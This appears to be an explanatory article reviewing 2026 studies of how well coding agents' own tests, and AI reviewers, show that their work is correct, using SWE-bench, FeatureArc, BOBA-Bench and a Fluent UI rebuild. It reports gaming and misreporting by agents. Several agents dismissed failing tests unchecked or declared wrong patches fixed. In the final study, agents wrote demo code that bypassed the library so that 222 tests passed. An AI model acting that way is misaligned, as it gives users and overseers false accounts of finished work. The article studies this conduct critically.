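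The 46.0% may be too high or too low as an estimate of what agents do when left alone. It includes runs in which the experimenters prompted the agent to think about its tests, and those prompts probably lowered the figure. It also excludes anything the agent did before its first edit, when it may have written a script to reproduce the bug.

A project that reused an agent's candidate-specific checks to judge other patches would reject correct ones. Suppose the fix should make a function raise an error, and the agent's test requires the exact error message the agent chose. The test fails on the buggy code, which raises no error, but also on the developer's fix, which words the message differently. Of the 1,377 checks that detected the bug, 26.9% failed on the developer's fix.

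Someone fixing a new bug has no developer's fix to compare against, so they cannot identify these overly specific tests by replay. They can still check whether a new test detects the bug by running it on the code without the fix. *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for tests written from bug reports, had already shown that keeping only the patches that made a previously failing self-generated test pass doubled coding agents' precision (the share of kept patches that were correct).

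### What these passes are worth

Of the 2,548 checks, 84.3% pass on the developer's fix and 46.0% pass on the buggy code, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of 1.8. Suppose someone runs a randomly chosen check on a program that is equally likely to be the fix or the buggy code. A pass raises the probability that the program is the fix from 50% to 65%.

For a regression-only check, the ratio in this comparison is exactly 1, so passing it leaves the probability at 50%. A check that fails on the buggy code and passes on the fix distinguishes those two versions, but it doesn't settle whether the agent's patch, a third version, is correct. Because the agent kept editing until its checks passed, any remaining fault is probably one that they miss. About a third of the runs ended with a patch that failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

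Runs with better evidence were more likely to succeed. Xu and Wu built a statistical model to predict which runs would pass the hidden tests. Using only background information about the tasks, the model ranked a successful run above an unsuccessful one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the quality of the agent's evidence raised this to 69%. This does not show that better tests caused the success, since an agent that understands a bug is likely to write both a better fix and a better test.

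### Telling the agent that its test also passed on the buggy code

The replay is quick enough to run while the agent is still working, so Xu and Wu tested whether agents would use the result. They ran each task twice under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent received no messages. In the second, each new passing check triggered a reminder that the check might cover only part of the issue, with advice to consider whether its result depended on the reported behaviour. In the third, the software ran each new passing check on the buggy code and reported the result to the agent, with similar advice. Comparing the second and third conditions separates the effect of the replay result from the effect of being prompted to think.

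| Share of runs | No message | Reminder | Result on the buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended with inadequate evidence | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Had at least one bug-discriminating check | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Passed the benchmark's hidden tests | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Compared with the reminder, the replay result cut inadequate closures by 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Before the experiment, Xu and Wu had set 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter, because they judged that a change of that size would affect which patches a project accepts. The estimate is below this threshold, although the interval includes it. The information very probably helped this model, but perhaps by less than they had considered important. The replays took a median of 11 seconds per run.

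Inadequate closures were 3.2 points lower with the reminder alone than with no message. Xu and Wu attribute roughly a third of the total improvement to the reminder, but the difference could be due to chance.

Xu and Wu repeated the experiment on 20 of the tasks with a second OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra. Without messages, 40.5% of its runs ended with inadequate evidence, compared with 18.9% for gpt-5.6-sol on the same tasks. The reminder reduced this by 7.5 percentage points, and adding the replay result had no detectable further effect. They conclude that the reminder is more broadly useful than the replay result. The evidence for this is weak, because with fewer than 40 runs per condition, 7.5 points is about three runs. The confidence interval for the added effect of the replay result ranges from 16 points better to 21 points worse.

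Another repetition kept gpt-5.6-sol but changed its scaffold, the software that determines how a model works through a task. The new scaffold required a plan before any work and a verification phase before submission. Only 8.3% of its runs without messages ended with inadequate evidence, so there was little for the messages to improve. This again involves only a few runs, but a built-in verification phase may help more than comments on individual tests.

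### Why better evidence need not produce more fixes

Agents that learned the results of their tests on the buggy code collected better evidence, but in the paired comparison their success rate was only half a percentage point higher than that of agents given the reminder. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 4.7, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. The information kept about eight runs in a hundred from ending with inadequate evidence. If half of those runs had contained a wrong patch and the agent had repaired every one, the success rate would have risen by about four points, which is still inside the interval.

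A smaller gain is more likely, because an agent that is told its test is weak can write a better test for the patch it already has. If the patch is right, the new test passes and provides better evidence, but the code stays the same. If the patch is wrong, the agent has to write a test that exposes the fault and then work out how to fix it.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, went further and told agents not to run tests at all. They tested Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) on 200 SWE-bench tasks. When told not to run tests, the agents had an average success rate 1.25 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Code sometimes ran tests anyway, so the team repeated half of its tasks with the test commands blocked. It solved 63 of these 100 tasks, compared with 67 when it could test freely. These samples are mostly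 too small to show that the rates are the same, but running tests did not determine the outcome of most of these tasks.

One reason is that the agents seldom needed, or at least seldom made, a second attempt at the code. Between 54% and 66% of their runs contained a single edit. When the patch was wrong, their own tests usually failed to reveal it. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without testing. Claude Code had tested its patch on 80 such tasks, and its tests passed at least once on 65 of them. Codex's tests passed at least once on all 52 of its tasks.

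In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents that write more tests solve more tasks. They analysed 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of these runs, six models worked under standard instructions, which advise testing edge cases but let the model decide whether and how to do so.

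| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks for which it wrote a test file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 tasks but solved nearly as many tasks as the best model. It may have tested in other ways, since the count excludes runs of the project's existing tests and short commands that the agent never saved to a file.

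Many of the files that the other five models wrote were barely tests in the usual sense. The five models' files contained 44,196 print statements and 8,796 assertions, about five to one. A print statement only displays a value, which the agent has to judge by eye, as the spreadsheet authors did. This can be a sensible way to learn how unfamiliar code behaves, but a file with only print statements will usually finish without an error whether or not the bug is still there.

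For the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions. They told GPT-5.2 to write at least one new test file, and it wrote one on 466 tasks where it had written none before. Its total stayed at 359 solved tasks, because it gained 27 and lost 27. It also produced about 20% more output tokens, the units of text that models generate. Gemini 3 Pro, given the same instruction, solved five fewer tasks. Kimi and DeepSeek were told not to write test files. Kimi solved 13 fewer tasks and read 49% fewer tokens, while DeepSeek solved 9 fewer and read 33% fewer.

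None of these differences in tasks solved is statistically significant, but that does not show that the test files are worthless. The results are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi. Each model tried each task only once per instruction, and some comparisons involved different versions of the agent software. Chen and colleagues also did not measure whether the tests could detect the bug. If many of the added tests resembled the one that checks whether a date is text, there is no reason to expect them to lead to more fixes.

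### When test results do improve the repair

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *ExecCritic* that good tests can raise the success rate. One agent writes a test from the bug report and the buggy code, without seeing any patch. The system uses the test only if the buggy code fails it. A second agent, which cannot change the test, then repairs the program. Whenever the test fails, this agent receives the output and can revise its patch, up to five times. The failing test gives the agent a reason to change the program, whereas in Xu and Wu's experiment the agent was told about the limits of a test that its patch had already passed.

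In one case, a Django function should have raised an error when given a list. The agent's first patch checked the value's type only if Python counted the value as true. Python counts an empty list as false, so the patch skipped the check and raised no error. The test used an empty list and failed, and the agent then corrected the condition.

One experiment measured how much test quality matters by giving the same repair agent, based on a small Qwen model, tests from different sources.

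| Source of the tests | Failed on the buggy code and passed on the developer's fix | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |

The Qwen model's own tests made its repairs worse. Every test the system used had failed on the buggy code, but a test that expects the wrong behaviour can also fail on that code. Additional training raised the share of Qwen's tests that agreed with the developer's fix to 62.2%, and the repair agent, which did not receive this training, then solved 64.1% of the tasks.

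GPT-5.6-sol also did better with tests written by the same model, rising from 81.5% to 85.7%. It gained only 0.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, where tasks usually have more hidden fail-to-pass tests. Tao and colleagues suspect that a test focused on one behaviour leaves the others uncovered. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computing time for writing tests and revising patches, which the agents without tests did not get.

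*ReProAgent* (2026) reports larger gains for a simpler repair system. When given the results of tests that reproduced the bug, the system solved 120 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, up from 99, and 226 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, up from 194.

Once an agent has used a test to revise its patch, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes this point and describes a study in which models wrote patches for 449 tasks. Before any revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches and 176 of GPT-4o's passed generated tests, but 50 and 58 of these, respectively, failed the hidden evaluation. In another trial, the models could use correct reproduction tests during the repair, and some of their patches passed those tests but broke other behaviour.

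### A test that detected the bug but accepted a wrong fix

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a wrong patch that passes a bug-discriminating test. Programs often collect output in memory and send it on in batches, and a call to `flush()` sends whatever is waiting. Django's management commands write their output through a wrapper object, whose `flush()` had no effect on the real output stream. Riccardi reported in *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work* that, as a result, the line naming the current step of a long database migration did not appear until the step had finished.

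The developers' test for the fix worked roughly like this, where `out` is the wrapper and `stream` is a mock of the real output:

```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert stream.flush.called
```

The last line checks only that something flushed the stream at some point. An agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-30B left `flush()` as it was and made `write()` flush the stream every time, so the two writes were enough to pass the test. Another model, Devstral Small 2, made `flush()` pass the call on to the stream, as Django's developers had done.

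Gao told the two patches apart by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before the call:

```python
out.write("Working...")
stream.flush.reset_mock()  # forget any earlier flush
out.flush()
assert stream.flush.called
```

Gao also tried an output object that has a `write` method but no `flush`, which Django had accepted before.

| Version | Developers' test | Test with the reset | Output object without `flush` |
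|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | Fails | Raises an error |
| Devstral's patch | Passes | Passes | Works |
| Developers' fix | Passes | Passes | Works |

Qwen's patch would probably have fixed the symptom in Riccardi's report, because it made each message leave the buffer as soon as the program wrote it. But the developers' test missed two problems: `flush()` still did nothing, and the patch broke a use that had worked before.

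Xu and Wu's method gives the test the best possible role with either patch, since the test fails on the buggy code and passes on both the agent's code and the developers' fix. Gao does not think this refutes the method, and the example covers only one bug and one wrong patch. But it shows a limit of replaying a test on the buggy code, which can establish that the test rejects the original mistake but not that it rejects a new one.

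The developers' test could pass on a correct version for an unintended reason. When Gao removed the line `out.flush()` from the test, it still passed on the developers' fix, apparently because Python flushes the stream when it discards the wrapper. The test with the reset also avoids this problem, because it checks for the flush immediately after the call, while the wrapper still exists.

In another of Gao's cases, regression tests exposed a faulty patch. Agents using Qwen and Devstral had to fix how the testing tool pytest retrieves recorded warnings. Both made it accept only warnings of exactly the requested type, when it had previously accepted subtypes too. The patch passed the two checks the agents had been given, and both declared the bug fixed. But a request for any kind of warning no longer found a `UserWarning`. That request had worked on both the buggy code and the developers' fix,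 so a passing test of it would count as regression-only. Pytest's existing tests included checks of this kind, and they failed on the patched code.

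## Coding agents that build on mistakes their own tests missed

In these repair experiments, each agent fixed one bug and stopped. When a user gives an agent one request after another without checking the results, any mistake its own tests miss becomes part of the code it builds on next. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 measure how often this happens and how it affects later requests.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Tencent built from the histories of 53 software projects. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature through two to ten stages. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a run, then one that also waits for the run to finish, and then support for file input. The agent works in one continuous session. After each stage, hidden tests check new and existing behaviour, but the agent never learns the result and receives the next specification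 whether or not its code passed.

Ten agents attempted every task, for a total of 2,630 stages. Together they passed 62.7% of first stages, but the complete feature worked at the end of 28.5% of runs. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features.

### What a passing self-test was worth

The agent's last self-test passed in 73.8% of stages. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The paper does not give a likelihood ratio, but one can be calculated from these figures, which imply the following counts per 1,000 stages.

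| Agent's last self-test | Passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 389 | 349 | 738 |
| Failed, missing or unclear | 115 | 147 | 262 |
| Total | 504 | 496 | 1,000 |

The self-test passed on 389 of the 504 correct stages (77%) and 349 of the 496 wrong ones (70%). A pass was about 1.1 times as likely on a correct stage as on a wrong one (the likelihood ratio), so it was almost worthless as evidence that the stage was correct.

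Differences in difficulty between stages do not seem to hide a stronger link between passing a self-test and success. Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same task, using the 161 stages where some agents ended with a passing self-test and others with a failing one. The success rate was 52.9% for agents with a passing self-test and 47.9% for those with a failing one.

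The ratio describes only the last test run. The agent may have used earlier runs to fix many mistakes, leaving mostly those its tests could not detect.

Of the stages that followed a failed stage, 22.6% passed the hidden tests. Among those that also ended with a passing self-test, 24.5% did, so the likelihood ratio is again about 1.1. After a passed stage, the figures are 70.2% and 71.3%, a ratio of about 1.05. A passing self-test added little information in either case, so the low pass rate after a failure is not explained by self-tests becoming worse at telling right from wrong. The chance of success depended mostly on whether the previous stage had worked.

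Testing every acceptance criterion helped only somewhat. The agent's checks covered all the criteria in 68.4% of stages, and 54.9% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% of stages where the checks covered only some. In 239 stages, the agent started from passing code, tested every criterion and ended with a passing self-test, but the hidden tests still failed. More than half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification.

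### Failing self-tests that agents dismissed

Another 367 stages ended with a failing self-test. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. Before saying so, it had run the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321 stages (7.2%).

Some of these dismissals may have been right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests for new behaviour. But about 201 of the 367 stages failed them. Even if those included all 46 stages without a dismissal, at least 155 of the 321 dismissals, or nearly half, came in stages where the new behaviour was wrong. The dismissed test did not necessarily point to the actual fault.

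Running a failing test on the earlier code takes little effort and resembles Xu and Wu's replay on the buggy code. If the test also fails there, the current stage did not cause the failure, but an earlier stage may have, because the agent wrote that code too. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never detected the earlier error. It detected the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a complete working feature.

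Three AI models assigned the labels for test results, dismissals and awareness, and one of them, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the agents tested. The paper's first author labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on 91% of the labels for test results, 93% for dismissals and 93% for awareness. Random errors at this rate would move the likelihood ratio somewhat closer to 1, but they could not make a strong check appear to have a ratio of 1.1.

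### From 95% of requests to 51% of chains

Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) presents Amazon's BOBA-Bench, which uses longer sequences. It contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request opens a new conversation on the code left by the previous one, and the agent does not know that the requests form a chain. A chain counts as complete if the code passes every hidden test after the twentieth request. Ten agents attempted each chain eight times.

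On average, the agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Much of this drop comes from small failure rates compounding over many requests. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 independent requests has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting them all right. Just under 40% of the agents' attempts at chains were flawless, meaning every request passed at its own step and no later change broke anything. For each agent, a constant failure rate per request predicts the share of flawless chains to within three percentage points.

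The 51% is higher because it counts only the final state of the code. On the agents' first attempts, about 39% of chains never failed. Another 13% failed at some point but passed every test by the end.

Within the chains, the ten agents completed between 66% and 84% of requests. This is consistent with the 95% because the benchmark counts a request as incomplete for as long as a repairable earlier mistake remains. The agents introduced a new failure in only 8.6% of the 55,545 requests. In a further 18.3%, they introduced none but an old one remained.

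The fall from 95% to 51% does not show that one mistake leads to others, because independent mistakes would accumulate in much the same way. To test whether one mistake does lead to others, Cuadron and Gupta had agents attempt later requests on different starting code.

### The same request on verified and unverified code

Cuadron and Gupta call code verified if it has passed all the hidden tests so far. They first asked whether verified code written by an agent is harder to build on than verified code written by people. Each agent retried the early requests in a project until its code passed, then attempted the next request both on that code and on the developers' code. Across eleven models, the success rate was on average one point lower on agent-written code than on the developers' code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

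This comparison somewhat favours the agents. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects dropped out because the agent never produced suitable verified code. Cuadron and Gupta had also removed 14 chains in which a model failed a hidden test when starting from its own code but passed when starting from the developers'. Their reason was sound, because the tests assumed details of the developers' implementation, but the removals also narrow the gap in results between the two kinds of starting code.

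To study unverified code, they took requests for which an agent had submitted code with a mistake and let the agent continue to the next request as if nothing were wrong. They counted only failures in the next request's own tests, not those left over from the mistake. The table gives these failure rates for three of the models.

| Model | After verified work | After a missed mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, on the developers' code |
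|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The first two columns exaggerate the effect of a mistake, because agents tend to make mistakes in difficult parts of a project, where the next request is often difficult too. The last column corrects for this by comparing results on the same requests. In that comparison, the missed mistake accounts for about 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also ran with different reasoning settings in the two conditions, so GPT-6 Astra's result is the cleanest evidence that a mistake makes the next request more likely to fail.

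Most mistakes also stayed in the code. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point during the first attempts, only 27% passed again.

### What agents ran before they reported success

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but 59% of the submissions with a mistake still followed a passing run. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The likelihood ratio, calculated as for FeatureArc, is about 1.04, which means that a passing run was almost as common before a faulty submission as before a correct one. Nearly 92% of the submissions that followed a passing run were correct, but only because most of the work was correct anyway.

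Cuadron and Gupta examined the commands behind 600 submissions from earlier runs of five models. Half of the submissions contained a mistake that the agent had missed, and the other half passed the hidden tests.

| Before submitting, the agent | Submissions with a missed mistake | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Ran the project's own test suite | 85.0% | 80.0% |
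| Wrote a test | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Saw a test fail | 76.7% | 62.3% |
| Got a pass from its last test run | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Got that pass and claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

Agents that missed a mistake had tested at least as much as the others. A difficult request gives an agent more reason to test, so this does not mean that testing caused the mistakes. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where agents that wrote tests ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved.

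At least 43 of the 300 submissions with a missed mistake failed a test in the hidden grader that the agent's own output had named. In each case, the output's last mention of that test reported a failure, but the agent still submitted its work.

In other cases, the agent had no test that could have revealed the mistake. GPT-5.6 was extending cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are markers that a programmer places above a function. Two of them had to register the function as a command even when used alone, and the agent's code did this. Request 9 asked the agent to let programmers combine all three. In a new conversation, the agent looked for earlier behaviour that it had to preserve, found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that there was none. After it redesigned them, a decorator used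 alone no longer registered anything, but all 41 application tests passed and the agent reported that the work was complete.

The agent could not see the text of request 8 or its hidden tests, though most real projects would have kept those tests in the repository. Cuadron and Gupta also tried making the tests of earlier requests visible, which raised success on the next request by four to five percentage points for the two models with a clean comparison. Some of that gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed.

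The fresh conversations may also explain why agents broke earlier behaviour so much more often in BOBA-Bench than in FeatureArc. In BOBA-Bench, broken earlier behaviour accounted for 44% of the first failures in a chain, usually because the agent had broken something it had built for an earlier request. In FeatureArc, where the agent keeps its session, only 3.3% of runs with a working new feature had broken the project's existing behaviour. The two figures count different things, and BOBA-Bench's chains are much longer, so the fresh conversations probably don't explain the whole difference.

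In a second case, an agent confirmed that a test failure predated its own work but misjudged the cause. An earlier request for the library lkml had specified output beginning `name {`. Two old tests in the repository still expected `name: {`, because the benchmark kept the updated tests hidden. While working on another request, Fable 5 saw the old tests fail, ran them on the code it had received, and found that they failed there too. It wrongly assumed that the fault was in the code rather than the outdated tests, added the colon, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

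### How far to trust the hidden tests

Language models wrote the specifications for both benchmarks, using the hidden tests as a guide, and may have left out things the tests require.

People reviewed the FeatureArc tasks. The first author also examined 60 stages in which a passing self-test conflicted with a hidden test. In 46, the specifications stated or implied the behavior the hidden test required, and in the other 14, that behavior followed from the existing code. With only 60 cases, up to about 5% of such conflicts could still involve a hidden test with no visible basis.

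No human has reviewed BOBA-Bench's specifications so far. Three AI models had to accept each one, but a fifth of the requests were never solved by either of two strong models that attempted them on the developers' code. These requests do not seem to account for the results, because agents completed them only 0.9 to 3.6 points less often than other requests within the chains.

AI judges also examined the 4,787 requests where the agents introduced a new failure, and blamed the hidden tests for 795 of them (17%). These labels are rough, because two models agreed on the exact cause only 55% of the time in an earlier comparison. Even if all 795 submissions were correct and had followed a passing self-test, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 1.04 to about 1.2.

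Hidden tests can also miss faults, so some of the code that Cuadron and Gupta count as verified may be faulty. The share of chains that actually worked is therefore probably below 51%.

### AI models as reviewers

An obvious way to catch mistakes that an agent's own tests miss is to have a second model review the work. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them, and could write and run their own tests.

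Seven of the reviewers, the four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter and accepted 40% to 55%, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of correct implementations. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, accepted about 92% of correct work and 77% of wrong work, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. GPT-6 Astra accepted about 42% of correct work and 40% of wrong work, so its approval was almost no evidence that the work was correct. A strict reviewer can look careful because it rejects so much, even if it rejects correct and wrong work at nearly the same rate.

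The strict reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They may have made the same misreading when reviewing their code as when writing it.

These wrong implementations are a hard test for any reviewer because the agent that wrote each one had missed the mistake, but such mistakes are also the ones that most need a second opinion. Some of the implementations were wrong only because they broke an earlier request, which a reviewer can easily miss when comparing the code with the current specification.

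*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its authors, who build a tool that includes AI review, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 Django patches that had all passed SWE-bench's tests. Stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort.

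Over all models and settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). They were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct patch as a wrong one, a weak likelihood ratio but better than any reviewer achieved on BOBA-Bench. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked. Without those patches, the study no longer supports the claim that higher effort catches more wrong ones.

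Asking for a more detailed review is not a reliable fix. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more often, or defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation.

### One message saying that the work was wrong

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much a reliable outside check would help. Whenever the code failed a hidden test after one of the first 19 requests, they gave the agent that request's specification again in a fresh conversation. They told it that "the repository does not satisfy the previous specification" and asked it to fix the code, but did not tell it what was wrong. The agent had one chance to fix it before the next request.

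Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance. The share of newly failing tests that passed after the next request rose from 8–30% to 28–60%, depending on the model. In a separate experiment with three models, starting a fresh conversation without the message did not make the next request more likely to succeed, so the fresh start does not explain the gain.

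A successful repair also seemed to make the next request less likely to fail. In the experiments where the agent kept its conversation, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a repair and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful attempt. But agents probably repaired the easier mistakes, so the repair itself may explain only part of this difference.

The extra round added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, and the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent in a fresh conversation has to work out again how the code is meant to behave before repairing it, and it can introduce new bugs in the process.

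Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round when told which tests had failed, compared with 16.8% when given only the bare message. Repeating the bare message for up to four rounds raised its repair rate to only 28.8%. Naming the failed tests also led to larger changes, and 12.0% of rounds with named tests broke a passing test, compared with 7.2% of rounds with the bare message. A user might provide similar help without writing a test by trying the program and describing what went wrong, though the experiment did not include such descriptions.

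The hidden tests triggered the message, so it arrived after every failure they detected and never after a pass. Few users have such a check. To test the effect of false alarms, Cuadron and Gupta also sent the message after some correct submissions on 100 of the chains. Opus 5.5 completed 76% of these chains without false alarms and 69% with no messages at all. It completed 71% when one in ten correct submissions drew a false alarm and 67% when half did, so at the higher rate the messages no longer helped. The strict AI reviewers raised false alarms at about that higher rate, and they also missed at least 40% of the wrong work, whereas this experiment reported every failure.

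## A component library rebuilt against 222 tests

FeatureArc and BOBA-Bench ran their hidden tests on the code the agent wrote for the request. Code meant for other programmers to reuse can be harder to test, because some of it can only be observed through a program that uses it. If an agent writes both the reusable code and that program, the tests may pass without running the part the user wanted.

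In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) set such a task at Microsoft. They used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and treated each combination as a separate agent. The agents had to rebuild a table component from Fluent UI, the component library behind Office 365 and Teams. The table lets users sort and select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the keyboard. The original has about 5,800 lines of code and works with React, a framework for building web pages. The agents had to write the new version for Angular, another such framework, as a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks". The original also served as the specification, so its behaviour settled any doubtful cases.

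The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column heading and checking the order of the rows. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests need a demo app that puts its components on a page. The original library passes all 222 tests, and a faithful copy would too.

### Eighteen runs under three conditions

In some runs, the agent had no access to the tests and decided for itself when the library was complete. In others, the agent could run the tests but saw only each test's name and result. Half of these runs included a warning to use the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the other half, the agent received no warning and could stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required. Each agent made three runs under each condition.

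| Agent | Access to the tests | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Features that bypassed the library in each run (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT | Yes, with the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
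| GPT | Yes, without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Agents working without the 222 tests delivered real libraries that failed 33 to 74 of them. The agents had checked their work with unit tests, which run small pieces of code in isolation. These did not test clicking, dragging or keyboard use. Claude's best run without the 222 tests produced a library that failed 33 of them. During that run, Claude considered trying the table in an automated browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic".

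Ma and colleagues blame the agents' choice of checks for these gaps. That is probably only part of the explanation, because an agent with access to the tests also learned from their names which behaviours to build. Claude also worked longer with the tests, for 65 to 221 minutes compared with 17 to 27 without them. The scores for runs without access to the tests are also less exact, because the researchers had to write a demo for each of those six libraries. A mistake in one demo raised a score from 148 to 170 before they corrected it, and they put the remaining uncertainty at up to eight tests per run.

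With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221 of the 222. In the remaining run, GPT opened the test command's help text but never ran the tests, and it finished after about nine minutes. The library it delivered had no demo, and passed 161 tests after the researchers wrote one.

### Which code produced the score

Passing all 222 tests shows that the demo behaves like the original table, but not whether the library produces that behavior. Ma and colleagues therefore audited the code that handles selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each feature, they looked for library code that tracks what the user has done, such as which rows are selected, and checked whether the demo called it.

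At least one feature bypassed the library in seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests, including two of Claude's six runs and five of GPT's six. In total, 4 of Claude's 24 features and 16 of GPT's 24 bypassed it. For 12 of these 20 features, the library contained an implementation but the demo used its own copy. For the other eight, the library either had no implementation or could only display the feature.

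Among the 11 runs with near-perfect scores, the library handled all four features in four runs and fewer in the other seven. A near-perfect score from an agent that had used the tests was therefore equally likely whether or not the library did the work, a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who compared GPT's runs by score would prefer one with 221 passes and no library to the one with 161 passes and a real library.

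The table makes the runs without tests look better than they were in this respect. Their zeros were almost guaranteed because the researchers wrote the demos for those runs and made them call the libraries. A fairer comparison is whether the library contained the feature's logic at all, which it did for 23 of 24 features in the runs without tests and 40 of 48 in the runs with them. In the runs with tests, all eight missing features came from three runs that didn't include the warning.

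Access to the tests also changed whether the agents delivered unit tests of their own. None of the 12 runs with access included any, even where the library provided all the functionality. Claude's three runs without access each included 10 or 11 files of them.

### Replacing a library method with one that does nothing

To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling one part of a system to see whether a result depends on it. They compared a Claude run and a GPT run that had both passed all 222 tests, including 29 for column resizing. Both libraries had a method called `setColumnWidth`, but only Claude's demo used it. In simplified form, the two demos handled a dragged column border like this:

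```typescript
// Claude's demo: the library changes the width
this.sizing.setColumnWidth(column, newWidth);

// GPT's demo: the demo changes the width itself
this.widths[column] = Math.max(minWidth, oldWidth + delta);
```

The researchers edited `setColumnWidth` in each library so that it did nothing, then reran the 29 tests. Claude's library failed 12 of them, but GPT's still passed all 29, so GPT's score could not have depended on that method.

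Claude's demo failed 12 of the tests, so the tests do check resizing, and GPT's passes must have come from its demo's own code. If Claude's demo had also kept passing, the tests might have been too weak to detect a column that no longer changes width.

The researchers repeated this for all 12 features with an unused implementation in the library, and no score changed. As a further control, they disabled keyboard navigation in two libraries whose demos did use it, and passes fell from 34 to 19 in one and from 34 to 27 in the other.

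The unused code, such as GPT's `setColumnWidth`, may work even though the score did not change. Ma and colleagues scored these runs only on the agents' demos. They did not connect the unused libraries to demos of their own, although they did this for the runs without tests, so nobody knows how many of the 222 tests those libraries would pass.

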